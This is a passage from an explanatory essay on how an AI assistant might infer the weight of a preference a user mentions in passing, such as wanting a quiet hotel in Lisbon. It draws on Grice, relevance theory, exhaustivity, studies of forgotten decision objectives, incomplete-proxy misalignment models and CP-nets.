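# How much weight an AI assistant should give to preferences a user mentions in passing

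## The problem and the basics of conversational meaning

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out requests written in everyday language. Most requests are underspecified, meaning that people name the task and perhaps a feature or two they would like, and leave the assistant to settle the rest. Users often mention a criterion (a feature by which they might judge the outcome) without indicating how much it matters relative to the criteria they did not mention, a gap that is easy to overlook. Pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words, has theories of how human listeners handle this gap. AI researchers treat it as a problem of estimating what a person wants from what they say and do.

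A user writes, "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference. Somewhere quiet would be nice." The user doesn't mention price, location within the city or breakfast, though most travellers care about all three to some degree. To pick a hotel, the assistant has to judge how much quiet matters compared with these other factors.

### Three readings, three hotels

On the exhaustive reading, only the criteria the user mentioned matter, so the assistant looks for the quietest hotel and ignores price. On the salient reading, quiet matters more than price, location or breakfast, but those still count. On the incidental reading, the mention is little or no evidence that quiet matters more than the other criteria, so the assistant should rank hotels much as it would have if the user had stopped after "for the conference". Quiet might still matter a great deal to this user, but on this reading the remark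 doesn't show that it does.

A reward function makes the difference exact. It is a rule that scores outcomes by how well they satisfy the user, often a weighted sum over criteria:

R(h) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Here h is a hotel, x₁ to x₄ are its scores for quiet, price, location and breakfast, and each weight w is how much a criterion counts relative to the others when the assistant compares options. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) used the same form for flights, with eight features such as carrier and price.

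Suppose the search finds three hotels, each scored from 0 to 1 on every criterion. A score of 1 is best, so a high price score means a cheap room. The Convent, on the edge of the city, is silent, expensive and nearly an hour from the venue. The Courtyard is on a back street a short tram ride away. The Avenue is cheap, serves a good breakfast and faces the conference centre across a six-lane road. Under the exhaustive reading, quiet gets all the weight. Suppose that under the salient reading quiet gets 0.55 and the other three criteria get 0.15 each, and that under the incidental reading all four get 0.25, assuming the assistant would have treated them equally without the remark.

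| Hotel | Quiet | Price | Location | Breakfast | Exhaustive total | Salient total | Incidental total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convent | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | **1.00** | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Courtyard | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | **0.68** | 0.60 |
| Avenue | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.57 | **0.75** |

Each reading leads to a different hotel. The scores are invented, but the result does not depend on the exact weights. If price, location and breakfast share the remaining weight, the Avenue wins when quiet has less than about 0.42 of the total, the Courtyard wins between that and 0.70, and the Convent wins above 0.70. The assistant only needs to know which of these ranges the weight falls in, but "would be nice" is too vague to determine even that.

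The weight a preference should get depends on how the scores are scaled. If all the available rooms cost within €10 of each other, even a traveller who is careful with money has little reason to let price decide. An assistant that stretches that €10 difference over the full range from 0 to 1 will give price too much influence.

People rarely say how much weight each of their preferences should get. Lin and colleagues paired online workers in a booking game, gave one player a hidden set of weights, and had that player describe the flight they wanted to a partner who booked it. Players wrote 2,568 messages across 813 games. Some messages did little more than point to one option. In others, players tried to describe as much of the hidden preferences as they could, but Lin and colleagues observe that the trade-offs between features stayed ambiguous even then. Unlike someone typing a hotel request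 between meetings, these players had the weights in front of them as numbers and earned points for conveying them.

### Weight, constraint and scope

It is easy to confuse how much weight to give a preference for quiet with whether the hotel must be quiet, or with how far the preference applies beyond this booking.

*ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for turning users' requirements into optimization problems, formally distinguishes conditions from preferences. Every acceptable solution must satisfy a hard constraint. A soft preference has a violation function, which is zero when the solution satisfies the preference and grows as the solution falls short. There are two common ways to handle violations. The weighted-penalty method adds them to whatever else the user wants to minimize. In a hotel search that minimizes the room rate, the weight on noise is the number of extra euros worth paying to avoid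 one unit of noise. The lexicographic method ranks preferences in tiers. If quiet ranks above price, the assistant first finds the hotels that do best on quiet, then uses price to choose among them.

A hard constraint on quiet sounds as strict as the exhaustive reading but picks a different hotel. If the hotel must score at least 0.7 for quiet, the Avenue is ruled out and the Convent and the Courtyard both pass. Quiet then no longer affects the choice, so the Courtyard wins easily on price, location and breakfast. The exhaustive reading would pick the Convent. The two also differ when every hotel in the city is noisy. A constraint then leaves the assistant with nothing to book, whereas a weight, however large, still leaves a best available option.

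Wording gives some help here. In *MAESTRO*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) built a cinema-booking assistant that records each preference with a description, a strength, and the booking stages to which it applies. A preference is hard if the user wrote something like "must" or "need", soft if they wrote something like "prefer" or "ideally", and soft by default if the wording is ambiguous. "Would be nice" is soft under any such rule. In an experiment with 33 participants, final bookings made with the system left fewer hard preferences unmet than those made with a plainer version, although success rates and completion times did not differ significantly. The record rightly separates strength from scope, but it does not store weight, so it marks two preferences as equally soft even if one matters ten times as much as the other.

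Users seem to want both hard and soft constraints. *U-Define* (2026) compared three versions of a language-model planning tool, one with both types of constraint, one with only soft constraints and one with only hard constraints. Removing the soft constraints lowered perceived usefulness and satisfaction. With only soft constraints, participants needed more rounds of fixing their constraints than with both, and one complained that the system gave five stars to a plan that broke hard rules. An assistant can therefore make a mistake by treating "would be nice" as a filter, which removes flexibility that people value, or by treating "I must be able to sleep" as a mild bonus.

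Scope is the range of tasks and occasions to which a stated preference applies. The user may want quiet in Lisbon because they are giving a talk at nine in the morning, or because they sleep badly everywhere. Scope varies independently of weight. Quiet could outweigh everything on this trip and be irrelevant on the next, or it could be a mild taste that holds for every hotel the user books. Lin and colleagues' game fixed scope by keeping the hidden weights the same in every round, so whatever the booking player learned carried over. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember preferences, isolates scope. Each item holds a preference and a request constant and changes only the situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one version and set it aside in the other, though it remains valid in both. For example, an item might store "prefers quiet hotels" and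 then have the user book a weekend for friends who want to stay above the bars. Searching for quiet anyway would be over-personalization, which means applying a known preference where the user would not want it. In the Lisbon request, "for the conference" ties the search to one occasion, which is a weak reason to keep the scope narrow.

### Saying and implicating

A user who says "Somewhere quiet would be nice" states only that a quiet place would be nice, but also conveys, without saying so, that the assistant should look for one. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) called this kind of meaning "implicature". A conversational implicature is one that a hearer works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating.

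Grice's cooperative principle is that speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at the stage it has reached. Grice spells this out in four maxims. Quantity is to be as informative as the exchange requires and, though Grice had some doubt about this part, no more so. A user who has a fixed budget but doesn't mention it falls short of Quantity. Quality is to be truthful, so the assistant may assume that the user really would like quiet. Relation is "Be relevant", so the assistant connects the remark to the hotel and does not take it as a stray thought about pleasant places. Manner is to be clear, brief and orderly. If a user spent three sentences on thin walls and slamming doors when "somewhere quiet" would have done, the assistant would have reason to ask why.

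Grice wrote the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and said himself that the scheme needed widening to cover directing what others do, which is the purpose of a hotel request. Widening it is not trivial, because his strict definition applies to meaning one thing by saying that something else is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* points out that this excludes imperatives and conveying something by not speaking, although both work in similar ways. "Find me a hotel" is therefore outside the strict theory, while "Somewhere quiet would be nice" is inside it. The user's silence about price is harder to classify, because it yields an implicature in the strict sense only if the user means something about price by saying what they said about quiet.

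To work out an implicature, a hearer uses the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both sides have all of this available and know that they do. Grice's pattern, applied to the request, runs as follows:

1. The user has said that somewhere quiet would be nice.
2. The assistant has no reason to think that the user is not cooperating.
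3. The remark would be irrelevant to a hotel search unless the user wanted noise to count in the choice.
4. The user knows, and knows the assistant knows, that the assistant can see this.
5. The user has done nothing to block the conclusion.
6. So the user intends the assistant to conclude, or is at least willing to let it conclude, that noise should count in the choice.

The argument depends on step 3, which establishes only that quiet should count for something. That is compatible with all three readings. To go further, the assistant needs a premise about what a cooperative user would have written if their preferences had been different. One candidate, based on Quantity, is that the user would have mentioned price if it had mattered. This leads to the exhaustive reading, but only under certain conditions about what the user knew and was trying to do. Another is that people mention what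 matters most to them, which leads to the salient reading. Relevance theory, a rival to Grice's account that weighs what a hearer gains from a remark against the effort of processing it, supports a similar conclusion in a different way.

Critics have objected to this looseness. Under Grice's definition, the hearer's supposition must be something the speaker has to believe for the remark to be cooperative. Often, any of several beliefs would make it cooperative. A user who cares only about quiet, one who cares mostly about quiet and one who added it as an afterthought could all write the Lisbon message in good faith. Grice accepted that in such cases the implicature is a disjunction of the possible explanations, and may be indeterminate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that amounts to giving up the requirement.

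The same pattern of argument also supports conclusions that nobody would draw. The user could have written "somewhere quiet and clean", which is more informative, but did not, so by the Quantity argument they must not care whether the room is clean. This argument has the same form as the one about price, so distinguishing the good inference from the bad one requires something other than form.

The philosopher Rysiew proposes one repair, which replaces what the speaker must believe with what the speaker is likely to believe. Another philosopher, Davis, objects that an implicature can exist even when the available evidence does not favour it over other interpretations. That is a fair objection to a definition of implicature, but it matters less to an assistant that has to book something and can only act on what is likely.

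Politeness also makes it harder to tell how strong a preference is, because speakers follow norms of tact as well as Grice's maxims, and the two sometimes clash. "Would be nice" can express a mild wish or politely understate a strong one.

### Why the user can take it back

A speaker can cancel an implicature because it rests on the assumption that they are cooperating in the ordinary way, and because what they said can be true while the implicature is false. The user can cancel it explicitly by saying, "Somewhere quiet would be nice, but don't go out of your way." This is not a contradiction, as it would be to ask for a hotel in Lisbon that must not be in Lisbon. Context can also cancel an implicature. If the user typed "Somewhere quiet would be nice" into a required comments box on a booking form, the words would no longer suggest that they had made a point of mentioning noise.

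Suppose the assistant adopts the exhaustive reading and infers that price does not matter. The user then writes, "Oh, and nothing over €150." This message cancels the assistant's inference, but an assistant that had stored the inference as something the user said would mistake the message for a change of mind. Any weight the assistant infers from a passing mention should be open to correction in the same way.

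### Common ground

In Grice's pattern, a hearer can use only common ground as context, rather than everything that is true. Stalnaker (2002) describes common ground as presumed background information that the participants share. Sharing information in this sense takes more than each participant having it, a distinction central to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024).

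If a user's employer caps hotel bills at €150 a night and the user mentioned the cap earlier in the conversation, the cap is common ground. The user has no need to repeat it, so their silence about price now means nothing. If the assistant instead found the cap in the user's email without the user's knowledge, both know about the cap, but the user has no reason to think the assistant does, so that can't be why they left out price. The assistant should still respect the cap.

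In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Clark (2025) uses a test from the philosopher David Lewis to decide whether a fact is common ground between two parties. It is if it has some basis that meets three conditions: both parties have information that the basis holds, the basis indicates to each of them that both have that information, and the basis indicates the fact itself. A chat transcript that both sides can see passes this test, but a silent search of the user's email fails because nothing about the search indicates to the user that the assistant has read the email.

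Clark also distinguishes personal common ground, which people build through joint experience and above all through conversation, from communal common ground, which they have as members of the same community. It is communal common ground that conference-goers generally want to be near the venue. If this user once complained to the assistant about a room over a nightclub, that is part of their personal common ground. Clark holds that chatbots have little basis for either kind, since they have no biography and belong to no community beyond the speakers of a language. Stored memories of past conversations add somewhat to the common ground, but only if the user knows what the assistant has kept. When there is little common ground, users have less reason to expect the assistant to fill in the obvious, and the assistant has less reason to assume that they left things out because they were obvious.

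### The question under discussion

Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, models conversation as a game organized around questions. A question sets up alternatives, and an assertion chooses among them. A remark is relevant if it addresses the question under discussion, which is the question, spoken or not, that the remark is meant to help answer. Requests are a third kind of move, which Roberts (2015), in *Introduction to Pragmatics*, calls a direction. A direction proposes a goal to the person addressed. If a user says "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference. Somewhere quiet would be nice," the first sentence is a direction and the second is an assertion, so the second at least partly answers some question about how to carry out the direction.

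The user never stated that question, so the assistant has to reconstruct it, and how it should interpret the request for quiet depends heavily on the result. If the question is "What does the hotel have to be like?", the exhaustive reading has some support, because on Roberts's account Quantity makes a complete answer preferable to a partial one, and quiet may be the complete answer. If it is "What should I look for besides the usual?", a fair price and a manageable journey still apply and quiet is an additional criterion, which is close to the salient reading. If it is "Would anything make the stay a little nicer?", quiet is an extra, and the assistant can infer almost nothing from the mention about how it ranks.

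Roberts ties these questions to domain goals, the things people want to achieve outside the conversation. People take up the questions that serve their goals. This user's goal is to attend a conference, which is evidence against a strictly exhaustive reading, because under that reading a silent hotel would be a good choice even if it were an hour from the venue. The user didn't list location as a criterion, but the phrase "for the conference" gives the assistant a reason to count it as one.

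Roberts argues that in spoken English the stressed part of a sentence reflects the question behind it, so a listener can infer the question from the stress. If the user stressed "quiet", the remark would suit a question about what sort of place to look for, while stress on "nice" would suit a question about how much the user would value quiet. A typed message has no spoken stress, so the assistant has to infer the question from the goal, the common ground and the choice of words.

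## When silence about other criteria means they do not matter

The exhaustive reading treats the user's silence about price as evidence that price doesn't matter to them. That sounds like a blunder, but there is a reasonable argument behind it:

1. The user knows every criterion that matters to them in this choice.
2. The user would have mentioned any criterion that mattered.
3. Mentioning one more would have cost them only a few words.
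4. The user mentioned quiet and nothing else.
5. So nothing else matters.

If a criterion mattered to the user, the ease of mentioning it supports the claim that they would have done so, because effort is the most common reason for leaving something out. We can see from the request that the user mentioned only quiet, apart from the words "for the conference". The conclusion that other criteria do not matter therefore depends on what the user knew, what they would have mentioned and how easily they could have mentioned it.

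### Complete answers and sufficient answers

Linguists have studied the same inference in answers to questions. *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning* (Schulz and van Rooij, 2005) begins with an example in which Ann asks who passed the examination and Bob answers, "John and Mary." Ann will normally conclude that nobody else passed, although Bob didn't say so. In 1984, Groenendijk and Stokhof gave a rule for this inference, which is to choose the smallest group of people whose passing would make the answer true. Bob's answer would still be true if Sue had also passed, but the rule leaves her out because John and Mary are enough to make it true. The exhaustive reading of the hotel request applies this rule to criteria and concludes that the user cares only about quiet, because that is the smallest set of criteria consistent with what they wrote.

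The rule fails when Ann asks who has a light and Bob answers, "John." Several people in the room may have a light, but Ann needs only one, so she infers nothing about the others. Schulz and van Rooij call this the mention-some reading, and the reading of the examination answer mention-all. The two questions have the same grammar but differ in how much information both speakers think Ann wants.

Many answers fall in between, because they are complete only for the group at issue. Mr. Smith asks an employee who was at yesterday's meeting and hears, again, "John and Mary." If Smith is keeping track of his own staff, he can infer that none of his other employees attended, but he can't infer anything about people from elsewhere. If both of them know that Smith is worried about rivals from other companies, he can infer that no other rivals came.

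That pattern suits the hotel request better than either extreme. The user may be listing everything that sets them apart from an ordinary conference visitor. If so, the assistant can infer quite a lot from their silence. They probably aren't bringing a dog and don't insist on a pool, because someone who wanted those things would expect to have to ask. But the assistant can't infer that they would pay any price, because nobody needs to say that they would rather pay less.

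### From silence to "no"

Computer programs make the same inference. Van Rooij and Schulz, in *Non-monotonic reasoning in interpretation*, give the example of a flight timetable. If it shows no direct flight from A to B, people assume there isn't one. In databases this is called the closed-world assumption, under which a system treats any fact missing from its records as false. The assumption saves an airline from recording all the routes it doesn't fly.

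The assumption is safe for timetables because whoever compiles one knows all the flights and undertakes to list them. Van Rooij and Schulz show how much depends on that knowledge. If a speaker says only "Alice passed" and has told everything relevant that they know, it follows that they don't know that Bob passed. To conclude that Bob did not pass, the hearer has to add that the speaker is competent, meaning roughly that they know who passed and who didn't. Without assuming competence, the assistant can infer from the hotel request only that the user had no concern about price that they were aware of and thought relevant. To conclude that price doesn't matter, the assistant has to assume that the user has a complete view of their own criteria.

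Lawyers have a maxim for the same inference, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, meaning that naming one thing excludes others. If a lease says that the tenant may keep a cat or a dog, a court may well infer that a parrot is not allowed. The inference is fair when the drafter wrote the clause carefully, considered every kind of pet and expected others to hold them to the wording. Courts set the maxim aside when the context suggests that the list was only illustrative or that the drafter never thought about the missing item. Someone who types a hotel request between meetings does not draft it that carefully or expect to be held to its exact wording.

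### Absent or merely normal

*Presumptive Meanings* (2000), by the linguist Levinson, sets out three rules of thumb that speakers and hearers share. Green, reviewing the book, quotes the first as "What isn't said, isn't" and the second as "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified." The third is that unusual wording signals an unusual situation. Levinson illustrates the rules with toy blocks. A hearer told that there is a blue pyramid on the red cube infers by the first rule that there is no cone on the cube, and by the second that the pyramid is an ordinary one resting directly on it. If the speaker instead says that the red cube supports a "blue cuboid block", the third rule suggests that the block isn't a true cube or isn't sitting squarely.

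The first two rules give opposite results for the hotel request. The rule "what isn't said, isn't" implies that the user doesn't care about price. The stereotype rule implies that "a hotel in Lisbon for the conference" means an ordinary conference hotel, at an ordinary price and within reach of the venue. The user left those details out because a hearer would fill them in. Language models also fill them in, in their own way.

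Levinson ranked the rules for cases of conflict, with "What isn't said, isn't" first and the stereotype rule last. This ranking favors the exhaustive reading only where there are salient contrasts, because the first rule doesn't work without them. A speaker describing toy blocks who says "pyramid" has ruled out "cone" and "cube", but a user who says "quiet" hasn't ruled out "cheap" in the same way, because a hotel can be both. Van Rooij and Schulz explain that linguists such as Horn and Gazdar tied these inferences to fixed scales of words, such as "some" and "all", because an unrestricted rule would produce far too many of them. The hotel request does contain one obvious contrast of this kind, between "would be nice" and "is essential". Politeness aside, the first rule sensibly implies that quiet is probably not a strict requirement.

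Some researchers also doubt that people apply such rules by default. Bultinck (2001), in *Review of Levinson, Presumptive Meanings*, objects that Levinson starts from a theoretical division between literal and inferred meaning and pays too little attention to how people use words. Levinson holds that "three" literally means "at least three" and that hearers infer "exactly three". Bultinck replies that in real texts a bare number, as in "John has three children", always means exactly that number. Van Rooij and Schulz review experiments that support this doubt. When participants read sentences containing "or" without any context, more than two-thirds preferred the reading without the usual inference "but not both". Most of the reading-time studies also count against the idea that readers first draw such inferences and then cancel them if they prove irrelevant. An assistant therefore has no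 good reason to apply "what isn't said, isn't" before considering what question the user was answering.

Levinson's reason for expecting such rules also affects the premise about how much effort it takes to mention a criterion. As Bultinck reports it, people form speech sounds about four times more slowly than they carry out the other processes involved in speech, so they save time by leaving hearers to infer what they can. Mentioning price takes little effort, but covering price, location, breakfast, cleanliness, safety, check-in times and the shower takes much more, so it makes sense for the user to mention only what the assistant couldn't guess. Some users will also have reasons to keep quiet. One problem for theories like Grice's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that speakers often have goals other than cooperating. A junior employee on a tight budget, for example,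 may not want to say so.

### People forget what matters to them

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found little support for the premise that users know their own criteria, even though it seems the safest premise of all. They asked people to list every objective (their term for a criterion) relevant to an important personal decision. The participants then saw a master list of possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and matched the ticked items to their own lists. Any ticked item they couldn't match was an objective they cared about but had failed to list unaided.

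Study 1 involved 84 full-time MBA students who had all chosen their own programme. The 62 who completed the task correctly listed an average of 7.4 objectives for that choice. They then ticked an average of 13.6 objectives on a master list of 28, only 6.0 of which matched anything they had written. When they ranked their ten most important objectives, an average of 4.0 were missing from their original lists. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the most important one. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the omissions. If it did, the students with the shortest lists should have recognized the most new objectives, but Bond and colleagues found no such pattern.

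These students ranked their objectives minutes after finding out which ones they had missed, and this could have influenced the rankings. Study 2 therefore put about a week between the two steps. The 70 executive MBA students in the final sample listed an average of 5.9 objectives and ticked 14.3, of which they had missed 7.7. Of these students, 79% had missed one of their top five objectives, and 35% had missed the most important one. Within the top ten, the missed objectives had an average rank of 5.8, compared with 5.1 for those the students had thought of themselves.

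The participants in Study 3 had not yet made their decision. They were 28 first-year MBA students looking for a summer internship, and they had a week to think, with a reminder and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they ticked 14.8 objectives, including 7.9 they had previously missed. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the missed objectives at 6.8 on average, the ones they had listed themselves at 7.4, and an objective that only five of them had ticked at 4.7.

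Bond and colleagues also describe interviews that Keeney held in the 1990s with 12 executives about the objectives of a new software company that the disc-drive maker Seagate was putting together. Each interview lasted about an hour. The combined answers gave 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 36% of the objectives, and only one had named more than half.

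People may tick more items when they are shown a long list, so the counts may exaggerate how much they forget. Bond and colleagues think the matching step understates forgetting, because participants were generous in deciding what their own lists already covered. One participant matched having a multicultural group of coworkers to having opportunities to meet senior managers. The studies also provide no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions, and choosing a hotel is simpler than choosing a degree, with fewer criteria to forget. Still, these participants were trying to list everything, while a user who adds a passing remark to a request is not. The importance ratings are the strongest evidence against treating the preferences a user mentions as a complete list. Participants cared about the criteria they left out almost as much as the ones they listed, so treating silence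 as indifference is more than a small error.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that simply asking people whether there is anything else, as an assistant might, achieves very little. They first looked into why people miss objectives. Of 78 students who explained their omissions in a task about buying a poster, about 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough. The data from 2008 fit both explanations. In Study 1, for example, participants produced 2.60 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.58 in the category they covered worst, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 expected if categories made no difference.

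In the main test of remedies, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts to extend their lists. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that the ones they miss are just as important.

| Prompt | Objectives added on average |
|---|---|
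| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |

Only 20% of the students who received the plain request added any objectives. Across the whole experiment, the objectives students added were about as important to them as their original ones. So if an assistant asks "Anything else?" and the user says no, that is weak evidence that the list is complete.

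Giving examples can make people overlook more of their own objectives. In another of the 2010 experiments, some students saw four sample objectives before they began their lists. They later recognized an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples. Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples anchored people's thinking. An assistant that asks "Anything else, such as price or location?" may learn little about the user's other criteria.

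### What an incomplete list costs

An incomplete list would do little harm if acting on it still left the user better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when it does the opposite. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a machine acts on an objective that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The model makes these assumptions:

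- A state s gives the level of every attribute, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each one.
- Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so once the machine reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The machine's proxy utility rises with each of the J mentioned attributes and ignores the others. The machine keeps changing the state until the proxy is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.

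Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the slack to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have finished. For example, searching for quiet alone led to the Convent, which had the worst price, location and breakfast of the three hotels.

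When an unmentioned attribute falls to its floor, gains elsewhere may make up for the loss. The second theorem identifies when they can't. It assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Then for any incomplete proxy, if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough, the process drives the person's utility to u or below. Since u can be as low as one likes, the final outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this guarantee holds only if the sets are compact. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the sets would be compact, since each further improvement in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses.

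One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two start at 7, for a total utility of 16. A machine that optimizes only revenue and engagement raises both at the expense of the others. Utility climbs to 20, the highest possible, when all four attributes stand at 5. But revenue and engagement can still rise, so the machine continues. If diversity and well-being fall to zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, and utility drops to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

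This model may not apply well to booking a hotel. The assistant is choosing among existing hotels, so the result can be no worse than the worst hotel in Lisbon. Improving one attribute also doesn't always worsen another, since a hotel on a back street can be both quieter and cheaper. The model fits better when an assistant has more freedom to shape the outcome. If a user asks it to make a program faster, for example, it could sacrifice readability or safety checks that the user never thought to mention.

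Even the attributes on the list can cause problems if the user values them only as a means to something else, as quiet may be a means to sleep. *Generating Objectives* also distinguishes means from ends, and counts both as objectives. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a valuable final goal by way of an intermediate one. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate goal, an agent that maximizes its average reward can stay there. The final goal gives a far larger reward, but pursuing it commits the agent to spending a very long time elsewhere, which lowers the average.

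Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two main remedies. One is for the machine to hold the unmentioned attributes at their starting values while it improves the mentioned ones. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain for the person. In the hotel search, a natural starting point is the hotel the assistant would have booked without the remark about quiet. The assistant would then look for a quieter hotel that is no worse in any other way. This method is safe but can be overly cautious. In the three-hotel example, the starting point is the Avenue, and neither of the quieter hotels matches it on price, location and breakfast, so the assistant would still book the Avenue.

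The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. A third theorem shows that small improvements in the proxy also improve the person's utility if the machine does not waste resources and the mentioned attributes are the ones the person cares about most in the current state. How much the person cares about attribute i is measured by (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained from a little more of the attribute relative to the resources it takes up. An assistant could therefore act on a mentioned criterion with some confidence, in small steps, if people reliably mentioned what matters most. But in Study 2, 35% of the students did not list their most important objective.

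### Preferences that hold all else equal

An assistant can also record what the user said without deciding whether the other criteria matter. It can treat the remark as an "all else equal" preference, which compares only outcomes that match in every other respect. "Somewhere quiet would be nice" then means that the user prefers the quieter of two hotels with the same price, location and breakfast. This doesn't settle whether the user would prefer the Convent to the Courtyard, because those hotels differ on everything.

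A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores preferences of this kind. Each criterion has a table showing which value the person prefers, and arrows show which preferences depend on others. *Commitments to Preferences in Dialogue* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2011) describes a traveller from Paris to Hong Kong who would rather fly by day than overnight, and who prefers a stop on a day flight but a non-stop flight overnight. The table for stops therefore has one row for each case. CP-nets contain no numerical weights, which suits the information people give in conversation.

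People often don't say enough to fill in even these tables. In *Extracting and Modelling Preferences from Dialogue*, Asher, Bonzon and Lascarides discuss the sentence "I want to go to the mall to eat something." The speaker prefers to go to the mall if they want to eat, but a listener can't tell what they prefer if they don't want to eat. Asher and colleagues use partial CP-nets, which can leave such entries blank. Cadilhac and colleagues point out that a system storing going to the mall and eating as two separate wishes might help the speaker get to the mall after they had already eaten.

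Cadilhac and colleagues studied 20 dialogues from Verbmobil, a collection of face-to-face conversations in which people arrange meetings, to work out how to build CP-nets from conversation. They wrote rules for how each kind of conversational move changes the tables. "I want X" adds a preference for X over its absence, an elaboration makes a new preference depend on an earlier one, and a correction replaces an entry. They compared the results with the judgments of three untrained annotators on three new dialogues. The rules matched the annotators' judgments about which preferences an utterance expressed 75.6% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 77.9% of the time. For corrections to earlier preferences, the figures were 85.7% and 81%. The rules did about as well as another person would have, but the test covered only 75 short units of speech on one topic, and the team had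 not yet implemented the method.

The exhaustive reading clearly fails in one of the dialogues. A speaker says they have some free time on almost every day except Fridays, then adds that they are busy on Thursday too. A listener who took Friday to be the only exception would have had to change their mind a moment later. About 10% of the moves in the collection revise or correct an earlier preference.

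To book a hotel, the assistant eventually has to make assumptions about the criteria the user left open, and its method can bring back the exhaustive reading. Cadilhac and colleagues assume indifference when a variable has come up in the conversation but the speaker has expressed no preference about it. If a user had asked whether hotels in Lisbon usually serve breakfast and said no more about it, their net would show that the user doesn't mind either way. A quiet hotel without breakfast would then rank above a noisy one with it. If the assistant did the same for price and location, it would book the Convent. Assuming the user wants what most conference visitors want would avoid this, but it would treat the user as typical.

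### Where the exhaustive reading is right

Some requests meet the conditions of the argument. An engineer who writes a formal software specification has time to think, often works from a template that prompts for forgotten items, and expects others to accept any software that meets the specification. A database query that sorts hotels by noise level is exhaustive because, under the rules of the query language, columns the user leaves out have no effect. A booking form comes close if it displays filters for price, location and breakfast. Users who leave those filters blank have at least seen them, as the MBA students had once they reached the master list, so a blank filter is much better evidence that a criterion doesn't matter to the user than its absence from a free-text message.

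Users can also exclude other criteria explicitly. Van Rooij and Schulz compare "Some of the students passed", which only suggests that not all of them did, with "Only some of the students passed", where this follows from the meaning of the words. Similarly, a user who writes "All I care about is quiet" has ruled out the other criteria and would contradict themselves by then setting a price limit, so the assistant should book the Convent.

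"My only requirement is that it's quiet" makes quiet the only hard constraint but leaves room for softer preferences, so the Courtyard wins if it is quiet enough. Even "All I care about is quiet" is complete only for the group at issue, like the answer Mr. Smith received. The user still expects the hotel to be in Lisbon and have a room free on the right dates.

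## Why mentioning a criterion usually raises its weight

Most users mention quiet in passing rather than writing "All I care about is quiet." The salient reading assumes less about these users than the exhaustive reading does. It requires only that they had some reason to mention noise, not that they knew all their criteria or tried to list them. Relevance theory, which Sperber and Wilson set out in the 1980s, explains why a hearer can usually assume they had such a reason.

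### Effect against effort

In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) define information as relevant to someone if, together with what they already assume, it makes a worthwhile difference to their picture of the world. They call this difference a positive cognitive effect. The most important kind is a conclusion that follows from the new information and the context together, but from neither alone. For example, someone who sees their train arrive, looks at their watch and remembers the timetable can conclude that the train is late. New information can also strengthen an assumption, or lead the person to revise or abandon it.

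A statement is more relevant the more cognitive effects it has and the less effort it takes to process. In one of Wilson and Sperber's examples, Mary dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and phones her host to ask about dinner. The host could truthfully say "We are serving meat", "We are serving chicken" or "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46". The second answer is more relevant than the first because Mary can draw every conclusion from it that she could draw from the first, and more. The third is logically equivalent to the second but less relevant, because Mary has to do some arithmetic to find that out. Wilson and Sperber offer only comparisons of this kind because they doubt that most effects and efforts can be measured numerically, so their theory is unlikely to produce a numerical weight, such as 0.55, for quiet.

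People attend to what seems relevant, so anyone who openly asks for their attention implies that what follows deserves it. Wilson and Sperber call this the presumption of optimal relevance. The hearer may presume that the utterance is relevant enough to be worth processing, and that it is the most relevant one the speaker was willing and able to produce.

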